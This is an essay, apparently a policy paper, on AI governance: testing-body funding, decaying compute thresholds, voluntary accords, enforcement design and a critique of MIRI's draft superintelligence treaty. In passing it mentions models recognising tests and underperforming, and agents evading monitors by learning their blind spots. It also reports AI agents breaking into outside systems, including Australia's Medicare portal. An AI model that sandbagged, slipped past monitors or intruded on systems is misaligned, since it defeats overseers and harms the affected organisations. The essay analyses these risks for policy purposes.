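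The delay matters less for competitive displacement than it might seem, because the high-risk rules govern how an employer uses AI to hire or manage people but don't limit how many people the employer may replace with AI.

### What the testing bodies can afford

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, is the main American office for testing advanced models. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress who want more money for CAISI note that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year and set aside $10 million of it, about 0.5%, for CAISI. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

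| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026, including part of a loan | About $15 million |
| Ceiling in a bill before Congress | $20 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs for its assigned tasks | $84 million |
| What the sponsor of the bill thinks it needs | About $100 million |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) arrived at $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, by costing each of CAISI's tasks and comparing them with staffing at similar organisations.

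The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The government also put £40 million into a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

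A poor testing body finds out late what new AI models can do. IFP says that companies keep secret much of what they know about their best models, and that policymakers get infrequent, sanitised briefings. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model capable of large-scale cyberattacks, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

With $84 million, CAISI would be better informed than the people making the decisions, but it would still have no authority over them. Transformer reports that no government department or AI company has to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict exports of Mythos. Britain's institute has no regulatory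 powers either, but its staff advise ministers and work with the intelligence agencies, and it regularly finds weaknesses that developers then list in their own safety documents.

### How a compute threshold decays

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the abilities that it was chosen to cover. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a capability that once needed C₀ FLOP will need this much after t years:

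C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP when the rule begins, and that the threshold is exactly there.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Assuming the same chip speed as before, 10,000 H100s need 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, the same chips could reach the same capability in 32 days if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or in eight days if it improves sixfold. In the sixfold case, 1,000 chips could reach it in 80 days in a building that satellites would probably miss, so the decay weakens verification as well as the rule.

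Nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that for language models it halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. Later that year Aaron Scher argued that the figure might be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with results others have already achieved. That estimate is an outlier, though it makes sense that followers would improve faster than the leader did, because they can copy published methods and train on the leader's output.

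There is also evidence that the decay is slower for small projects. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual algorithmic improvements in 2025 and found that most of the gains since 2012 came from methods that help much more at large scale. If that is right, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips benefits less from new algorithms than the estimates for the frontier imply.

A fixed threshold also begins to cover models that nobody meant to regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was probably the first model above that line, in early 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. As developers spend more on training, the rule covers more ordinary models while missing dangerous ones trained with less compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made part of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill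 to regulate the largest models. He said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

### The fear of handing the lead to a rival

Newsom was also under heavy pressure. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group strongly critical of the industry, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but the company was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, while eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it could hurt California's innovation economy. The EU dropped a planned AI liability law in February 2025.

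*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes how governments use AI, privacy and copyright law to help their own companies compete, while those companies try to shape the laws. Separate national rules make regulatory arbitrage easy, and if countries prevent it, companies may have to meet different demands in every market. Countries with similar interests can reduce both problems by forming a club with common rules, but Lancieri et al. expect the high stakes to push governments towards isolation instead. Their account draws on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. It describes the incentives convincingly but does not measure their strength.

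Scholars call it regulatory capture when companies bend a rule to their own interests. Capture can make rules stricter as well as weaker. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company with thousands of lawyers can handle a reporting duty that would put a start-up out of business.

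That worry is part of a serious case for restraint in regulating AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. OpenAI has told the US government that China's Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030. On this view, a democracy that slows its own progress may let a worse government set the terms. Supporters of restraint can add that early rules write early guesses into law, as the AI Act's first draft would have done, and that existing law already punishes fraud, negligence and hacking.

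Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that abandoning safety rules would not bring the security its supporters promise. They assume that a lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. They also assume that rules slow companies down, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Finally, they assume that being ahead makes a country safer, but a careless race spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone, including the country's enemies.

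The point about security seems the strongest of these. The shrinking gap is harder to interpret because it supports both sides. If rivals can copy a capability within months, a country gains little by cutting corners to develop it first, but it also gains little protection by holding back alone. And if AI soon speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might matter. Abiri's evidence about the cost of rules comes mostly from environmental law, where compliance is usually a small expense. Three months of extra testing could cost a leading AI developer much more.

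### Whether companies actually leave

Governments often weaken rules because they expect companies to move abroad. But a factory owner has to weigh the cost of installing a filter against the cost of moving the factory. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on environmental regulation and found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small.

Software companies can move more easily, but they have less reason to do so if the rule applies to whoever sells in the country, as the AI Act does. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He took this back within days, and the company has since opened several European offices. Companies more often delay or withhold products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after most of the world, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe,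 blaming uncertainty over data protection law.

The companies that never start are probably a bigger loss than the ones that leave. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the vanished apps may not have been worth keeping, since the law was meant to stop certain uses of personal data. Still, the drop in apps is better evidence for restraint in regulating than any company's threat to leave, and a good reason to exempt small developers from expensive duties when their models pose little danger.

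None of this evidence covers a rule strict enough to stop competitive displacement. Such a rule would remove a large advantage, so companies would try much harder to escape it than they try to escape a privacy law. The evidence is also of little use for judging the slower process that worried Bostrom, in which companies don't leave but the whole country gradually falls behind.

### Promises that companies can change

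In a policy published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. A new version without that pledge took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Critics can fairly call this a broken promise, but it is also what the theory of competitive displacement predicts. Bostrom expected governments to weaken burdensome rules before any rival had overtaken them, and a company can do so faster because it needs no vote in parliament. A serious weakness of the new condition is that the pledge lapses in a close race, when no developer has a significant lead and cutting corners is most tempting.

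The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a promise by several competitors at once. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that track what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

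Companies should find a shared promise easier to keep than a solitary one, because none of them has to be careful alone. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own examiner, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

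A voluntary commitment could still gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If most of the industry hires outside auditors, a company that doesn't will find it harder to persuade a court that it took proper care. The FTC is also investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises audits it never carries out may be deceiving its customers.

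The White House later added some dates. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. The dates improve on the original wording because they make it possible to see whether a company has done what it promised, but the expected penalty for missing one is still close to zero.

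### Building updates into the rule

The accord took far less time to write than the AI Act, but it cannot be enforced. A good rule would be binding and still quick to change, and legislators can attempt this in several ways.

Regulators could set rules by what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it. For example, the strict duties might begin when a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. This trigger doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, but a model has to be trained before anyone can test it, and the test may miss something. IFP points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find out what it can do. A model might also recognise a test and underperform. I would require developers to test any model above a low compute threshold, and apply the strict duties to those that meet the capability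 trigger.

A legislature can also let an agency change the numbers. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. If the process takes nine months, METR's measure of capability grows about 2.4-fold in that time, compared with 512-fold over the 63 months the original rules took. Members of the Montreal Protocol can similarly tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer states. The change then binds all members, including those that voted against it.

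An agency that can tighten a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly under pressure. Legislators could prevent this by letting the agency tighten the rule alone but requiring a vote to relax it. That protects the rule from lobbyists but makes mistakes harder to undo. If the agency tightens the rule in response to a false alarm, companies may have to follow the stricter version for years.

A law could tighten its threshold automatically, without any further decision, for example by starting at 10²⁶ FLOP and dividing by three every year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If they improve only 1.8-fold a year, it will by then cover models trained with about a fifth of the compute that the dangerous capability needs. Either way, the threshold reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years. Inspectors who rely on finding large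 buildings can't enforce a limit that low, so automatic tightening works only as long as verification keeps improving too.

Another option is to give the rule an expiry date, so that legislators have to look at it again. But this makes the rule easier to end, because its opponents only need to block its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it. A developer that expects the rule to lapse in two years may also stockpile chips and wait. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the exemptions. If an exemption for internal research ran out every two years, the companies that wanted to keep it would have to show that it was still safe, and a deadlocked legislature would leave the stricter rule in place.

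### Evaluators and software inside the companies

Updating a rule quickly doesn't help if the regulator learns about new capabilities months late. One answer is to station evaluators inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, with free access to the site, so they see problems before anyone has written a report.

Resident evaluators are expensive for today's testing bodies. IFP puts the full cost of a technical expert at about $350,000 a year. Ten at each of six companies would cost $21 million, which is more than CAISI's funding. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that such experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

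The other risk is that people who work beside a company's staff every day start to see things its way, particularly if they hope for a job there. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. The nuclear regulator moves its inspectors to another site after seven years at most. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, and banning them from joining the company for some time afterwards would help, though it would make recruitment harder.

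Even a large team can't read everything AI agents do. OpenAI had to review billions of past runs to find the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. Automated supervision would use software, including other AI models, to watch the agents as they work. Suppose a company's agents carry out a billion runs a month, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000, producing 10,000 false alarms. If each takes an hour to check, the company needs about 60 full-time reviewers. A large developer can afford to hire that many people, but they would be beyond CAISI's budget.

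A false alarm only wastes time, but missing a bad run is worse. This can happen if the monitor and the agent come from the same model and share blind spots, or if an agent learns what the monitor overlooks. The regulator may also have to get its monitor from one of the companies it regulates. At a minimum, the regulator should choose the monitor itself and test whether it catches deliberately planted bad runs.

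### Rules that wait for rivals

All these devices address slowness, but a government that fears losing the lead will not use them, or will use them to relax the rule. To reduce that fear, a legislature could pass the strict duties now, to take effect only when rival countries adopt equivalent ones. This is a national version of a treaty's minimum-participation clause. It also resembles Anthropic's revised pledge, except that the condition would be public and a court could decide whether rivals had met it.

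Each country might then wait for the others forever, leaving developers free to cut corners. So the law should exempt duties that barely slow developers down from the condition. Incident reporting is the best candidate. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Trump administration's task force on AI, said in October 2026 that it was considering mandatory reporting, although he also said the government should avoid holding developers back. If an administration this hostile to regulation can consider a reporting law, other governments have little reason to wait for a treaty before passing one.

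## Keeping enforcement from becoming a central power

A rule strong enough to stop competitive displacement needs inspectors in data centres, a register of chips, and someone able to close markets or cut off power. The more reliably these enforcers can act everywhere, the more they resemble the central authority the rule was meant to replace. Assadi observes that today's global institutions can withhold aid or market access but can't use force against a state that defies them. If they could enforce their decisions directly, he says, they would be a world government.

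His test, a monopoly on legitimate force, already gives no clear answer for loose confederations. AI may blur the boundary further, because a body that controlled the world's chips could dictate to governments without an army. So it helps to ask several other questions about a design besides who holds force. The last column of the table describes an invented extreme case.

| | Montreal Protocol | EU AI Act | A body that can switch off any large data centre |
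|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds force? | Member states | Member states | The body itself |
| Who can change the rule? | Members, some limits by a two-thirds vote | EU legislators, with some numbers left to the Commission | The body's council |
| Can a member leave? | Yes, with a year's notice | Only by leaving the EU | Not while the switches stay in place |
| How wide is the subject? | Listed chemicals | AI | On paper AI, in practice anything that runs on chips |
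| Could the surveillance serve other ends? | Hardly | To some extent, since officials can demand company documents | Yes, if it can see what everyone is computing |

People can easily misjudge how broad a treaty is, because its scope can grow without any change to its text. A treaty on AI chips is narrow while chips do a small part of the world's work, but the same treaty would cover nearly everything if AI later ran most companies and armies.

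Withdrawal terms are also difficult to set. Members who can never leave have given up their independence, but the rule won't stop displacement if they can leave overnight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI rule could allow withdrawal but require a notice period longer than a state would need to gain a decisive lead, with inspections continuing throughout.

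### How the fishers of Alanya policed themselves

SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes how the Turkish fishers Elinor Ostrom wrote about managed without a separate enforcer. In the late 1970s about 100 of them worked from 45 small boats. They had been crowding the best spots and intercepting one another's fish since 1960, and took about 15 years to develop a solution.

Each September the fishers met in a coffee house, where a master fisherman listed everyone who wanted to take part and the named fishing spots. They drew lots for starting spots, then moved their boats one spot east each day until January and one spot west each day after that, as the fish migrated back. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 spots, so a few fishers drew blanks and mended their nets until their turn came.

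The rotation made monitoring almost effortless. A fisher who sneaked into the best spot would meet the crew whose turn it was, who had good reason to object. Offenders faced their neighbours' disapproval, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence.

Kaivanto (2018) models such a lottery as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each participant an action and nobody gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. Suppose a good spot yields 10 and a poor one 4, but two boats at the good spot tangle their nets and get only 3 each. The boat that drew the poor spot would get 1 less by moving to the good one, so it stays. If the boats take turns, each averages 7.

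The arrangement would collapse if an intruder could get 6 at the good spot, and a state that secretly breaks an AI rule is often in that position. Taking turns is also harder in AI because a developer that took its turn in the lead might never give it up, whereas a day at the best spot gives a fisher no advantage the next day.

Alanya had some outside help too, although Assadi says it required no outside power. The fishers deposited their agreement with the mayor and the gendarmerie. According to SES Library, these officials were unlikely to enforce it, but they could have. The fishers also relied on a loose reading of a national law that gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

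Ostrom identified several conditions that long-lived arrangements of this kind tend to share. The ratings for AI in this table are judgements.

| Condition | Alanya | A worldwide AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use what | Known boats, named spots | Possible for large data centres, not for published models |
| Users help write the rules | Yearly meeting | Possible for a few leading states, but most people affected would have no seat |
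| Users watch one another | By sight, while fishing | Requires inspectors, because the work happens in guarded buildings |
| Penalties start small | Disapproval first | Suitable for late reports, too slow for a catastrophic model |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | Among neighbours | Among governments, often over years |
| A higher authority accepts the arrangement | Mayor and gendarmerie | None exists |

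*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) is more optimistic, concluding that Ostrom's conditions apply fairly well to global resources and the risks of new technologies, though the list needs some changes. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) considered large-scale resources among the hardest to manage. It pointed out that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but there is only one globe to experiment with.

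Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argue in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation. This supports Trager and colleagues' proposal to audit national regulators rather than replace them. Regulators that already have companies' cooperation could keep it, and the international body would need fewer inspectors and less power.

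### One institution or many

Another way to limit central power is to divide enforcement among several institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised and divided governance using the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties.

A central institution has more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Environmental governance is much more fragmented. When some replacements for CFCs turned out to be greenhouse gases, ozone and climate policy conflicted for years because no institution had the authority to settle the matter.

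But central institutions can be slow to agree. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. A smaller group of like-minded states may be quicker, though its rule will leave a larger share uncovered.

Cihon and colleagues find that capture is a danger whether governance is centralised or split among several institutions. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, while several institutions favour companies and states rich enough to send people to every meeting. Powerful states can also choose whichever forum suits them. Richer countries, for example, moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Yet changing forums can break a deadlock, as when campaigners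 left stalled UN talks and obtained a separate treaty banning landmines.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution may fail all at once, or survive as a useless body that blocks better ones. They say a fragmented system would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed together. For a rule against displacement, this is true only if the parts overlap. Suppose five regulators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. If all five check every developer, the chance that all of them fail is about one in three million. If each covers a different region, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one region has no working regulator, and rule-breakers can move there.

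Their example of a strong institution, the WTO, has since become weaker. In December 2019 its appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that lost a case could then avoid the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution matter more than how centralised it is, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argue for strengthening existing institutions and the links between them, because rivalry between states makes an ambitious new one unrealistic. That may be the best governments can do for many AI problems, but loosely linked institutions would leave gaps. A reasonable compromise would be to have one chip register and one set of thresholds,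 because a single gap in either could defeat the rule. Testing, licensing and liability would be left to national regulators who check each other's work.

### Loyal copies as police

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how digital minds could make enforcement far more reliable. Engineers would put an emulated brain through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and examine its software directly, until they were confident of its loyalties. They would then save it and run as many copies as they needed for a police force, an army or a civil service. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one from the same file replaced it, so that experience didn't have time to change its values. Each of the other residents could have a copy watching them.

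Rival states could also use copies to inspect each other. Each state would contribute its own trusted copies to a joint team, and any member could raise the alarm. The team's messages would be short and public so nobody could hide a code in them. Regular resets would erase any secrets the inspectors had learned. Shulman thinks states might therefore accept inspections they would never allow from foreign human inspectors.

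He recognises that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Dictators have always needed officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order or reveal it. If 1,000 people must carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly will. But 1,000 identical copies of an AI will probably all decide alike, so the chance of exposure stays close to 1 per cent.

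A world government of this kind would also face no outside pressure. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no other society with a better way of life.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would bring such large gains. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that loyalty is usually strong in small teams and weak in whole nations, and that keeping values the same across a huge system may take a lot of resources. Copies also have to adapt to different jobs, and there may be no known way to merge what they learn into one mind. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same coordination with fewer resources.

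Hanson's objection applies more to an economy of identical minds than to a police force of them, because inspectors do a narrower range of work and a government might accept some inefficiency in return for loyalty. But an inspector that forgets everything each week will not learn to recognize new ways of cheating unless somebody updates the saved file, and this would give control of the entire force to whoever controls the updates.

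Nobody can emulate a human brain, but AI models can already be copied exactly. A regulator that ran all its monitoring on one model would have some of the uniformity Shulman describes, but it could not test the model's loyalty nearly as well.

### Harsh competition or oppressive control

According to Carlsmith, too little control may let competition eliminate much of what people value, while too much may lead to tyranny or to the milder problems of a monopoly, such as incompetence, sameness and an end to experimentation. He warns against comparing competition with one's favourite form of control, because trying to create that form may produce a worse one.

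The worse unchecked competition would be, the more risk of tyranny is worth accepting to prevent it. Suppose a well-run rule leads to a future worth 100, and tyranny to one worth 0. If unchecked competition would lead to a future worth 40, the rule is worth adopting as long as the chance of tyranny is below 60 per cent. If competition would lead to a future worth 80, the limit falls to 20 per cent. Both limits halve if tyranny is worth minus 100 instead of 0.

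Carlsmith is unsure how bleak the competitive world would be. Even agents with locust-like values would need enough intelligence to build spaceships, and any mind that is capable and self-reflective enough might be conscious. But he finds a terrible outcome plausible enough that he would not simply let competition run.

At Carlsmith's talk, one questioner suggested banning locust-like agents and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would be better if it were enough, but other traits might also give bad values an advantage. Competition also gradually rewards agents for wanting growth for its own sake, so regulators might have to monitor everyone to find the few agents the ban covers.

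### Safeguards on the enforcers

A narrow mandate should therefore limit what the enforcers may learn and do, as well as which conduct they may punish. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN replaced the inspection body later that year. An AI treaty could forbid members to use inspection data for anything except enforcing the treaty, and require inspectors to delete it after a fixed period. But a spy agency could secretly break both rules, so it is safer not to collect the data.

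Separating inspection from punishment makes enforcement harder to abuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. Suppose a hostile state has an independent 5 per cent chance of controlling each body. If both must agree before anyone is punished, the chance that the hostile state can punish an innocent country falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. But control of either body is now enough to protect a guilty country, so the chance of that rises from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. The Security Council has this weakness in an extreme form, since any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions. A treaty could avoid the veto by making modest penalties automatic after a confirmed breach unless a large majority votes to cancel them.

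Judicial review would let companies and states challenge a penalty. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets frozen in the EU after the UN listed him as a suspected supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure against him, partly because he had not been able to see and answer the evidence. The UN created an ombudsperson the following year to examine requests for removal from the list. National and regional courts can restrain an international enforcer, but one too willing to help its own country's companies could let them escape the rule.

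Courts are also slow, so an AI treaty could let inspectors halt a training run for 30 days and require a judge's approval for a longer halt. Most developers could survive a mistaken 30-day halt, especially with compensation. The treaty should also keep judges in office until their successors take over, so that no state can shut down the court by blocking appointments.

Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates and periodic renegotiation to keep institutions from becoming rigid. Expiry dates are best applied to the enforcers' most intrusive powers, such as unannounced searches, while ordinary duties and chip counts continue. But an expiry date restrains only an enforcer that depends on others for money, electricity or staff, so a force of loyal AI copies with its own power stations could ignore it.

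Inspection methods that reveal only whether a party is complying would protect secrets from the inspectors as well as from rival states. In nuclear disarmament, for example, a device called an information barrier could measure a warhead and display only "yes" or "no". But such a device is hard to trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, in which entrants wrote software for such a barrier that appeared to work correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program changed how much data the barrier analysed, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

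A device that checks AI training could contain a similar trick. According to Assadi's notes, the winning program might not have worked in a language that lets engineers prove mathematically what a program does, although people could still misunderstand what they had proved. Each side could also write its own version of the checking software and run both versions on the same measurements. To cheat without making the results disagree, a state would have to corrupt its rival's version as well as its own.

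## A full proposal tested: the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is detailed enough to test against every requirement for such a rule. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published it in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that building it with present methods would lead to human extinction, and they want states to prevent anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely, which might take decades.

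The draft agreement grew out of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier draft relied on a highly centralised authority, and its drafters admitted that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The newer draft leaves most inspections to the United States and China.

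### What the draft requires

The draft sets three main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- A run of more than 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the building, who check that it uses only methods on an approved list.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a declared and monitored data centre.

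People could keep using the models they already have.

States would also have to stop or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps developers spread training across hidden sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work on a topic that was prohibited outright. Each state would punish its own offenders.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. If anyone tried to build a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

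### Strictness

Article IV obliges each state to "ban and prohibit" training above the cap. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and a run that size costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft sets its limit well below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that even this limit is a gamble.

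If enforced, the cap is strict enough to stop one developer from overtaking another by training a bigger model. The draft is much more lenient towards existing models, which the drafters did not consider dangerous enough to need strict controls. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. That is far from superintelligence, but it casts some doubt on the drafters' judgement. The drafters accept that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Evidence that a model already in use can do either would mean that the draft is not strict enough.

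### How quickly a hidden cluster could reach the cap

Article V requires every cluster above the size limit to be "located in facilities declared to the CTB", the technical body. To see what happens if a state hides one, suppose that each H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is the drafters' own assumption. It is about two and a half times a fair guess for ordinary training, because they expect a cheat to use a faster, less precise mode. A run of C FLOP on n chips then takes this many seconds:

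T = C / (n × 9.9 × 10¹⁴)

A thousand chips reach the cap in about 11.7 days. The table also shows how long a violator would need for a run a hundred times larger, and when the drafters expect authorities to have found clusters of each size.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Target for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |
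| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 1 |

Inspectors would probably not stop a breach of the cap while it was happening. A run on 10,000 chips would be over before the accused state's 36-hour deadline to acknowledge a complaint. If the run used 1,000 chips, checks that find 76 per cent of hidden clusters in a year would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding the cluster in time.

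The low cap makes this less alarming, because a violator who has just passed it would have a model weaker than many already in use. If the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 chips would take 3.2 years to reach it, and independent checks of the same quality would find 99 per cent of such clusters by then. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be far more dangerous. The drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, though satellites could probably spot a site holding that many.

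The draft therefore passes the visibility test for large clusters but probably fails it for the smallest. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The timetable is also inconsistent, since Article V gives states 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 chips, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest. A trial in which inspectors searched for deliberately hidden clusters of 100 and 1,000 chips would show whether they could find them.

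Forbidden research is harder to detect than chips. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But the drafters admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### Penalties

Under Article XI, the Council can call for sanctions or require "relinquishment of AI hardware". Losing its chips would deprive a violator of much of what it hoped to gain. But the Council acts only by consensus, and the draft does not take away an accused member's vote, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, or even a surprise inspection of its own sites.

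The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. In a council of two, that rule would make every inspection automatic.

Article XII partly makes up for the veto. Any member with credible evidence can act alone, by sabotaging a project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre, and the Council reviews the action. The other members promise not to treat "measured Protective Actions" as provocative. But punishing China then depends on the United States being willing to attack a nuclear power, and vice versa. The draft could deter a small state, but it could not reliably deter China or the United States, the two that matter most. A kill switch in each country's data centres that the other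 could use would change that. The drafters mention this option but do not include it.

### Membership

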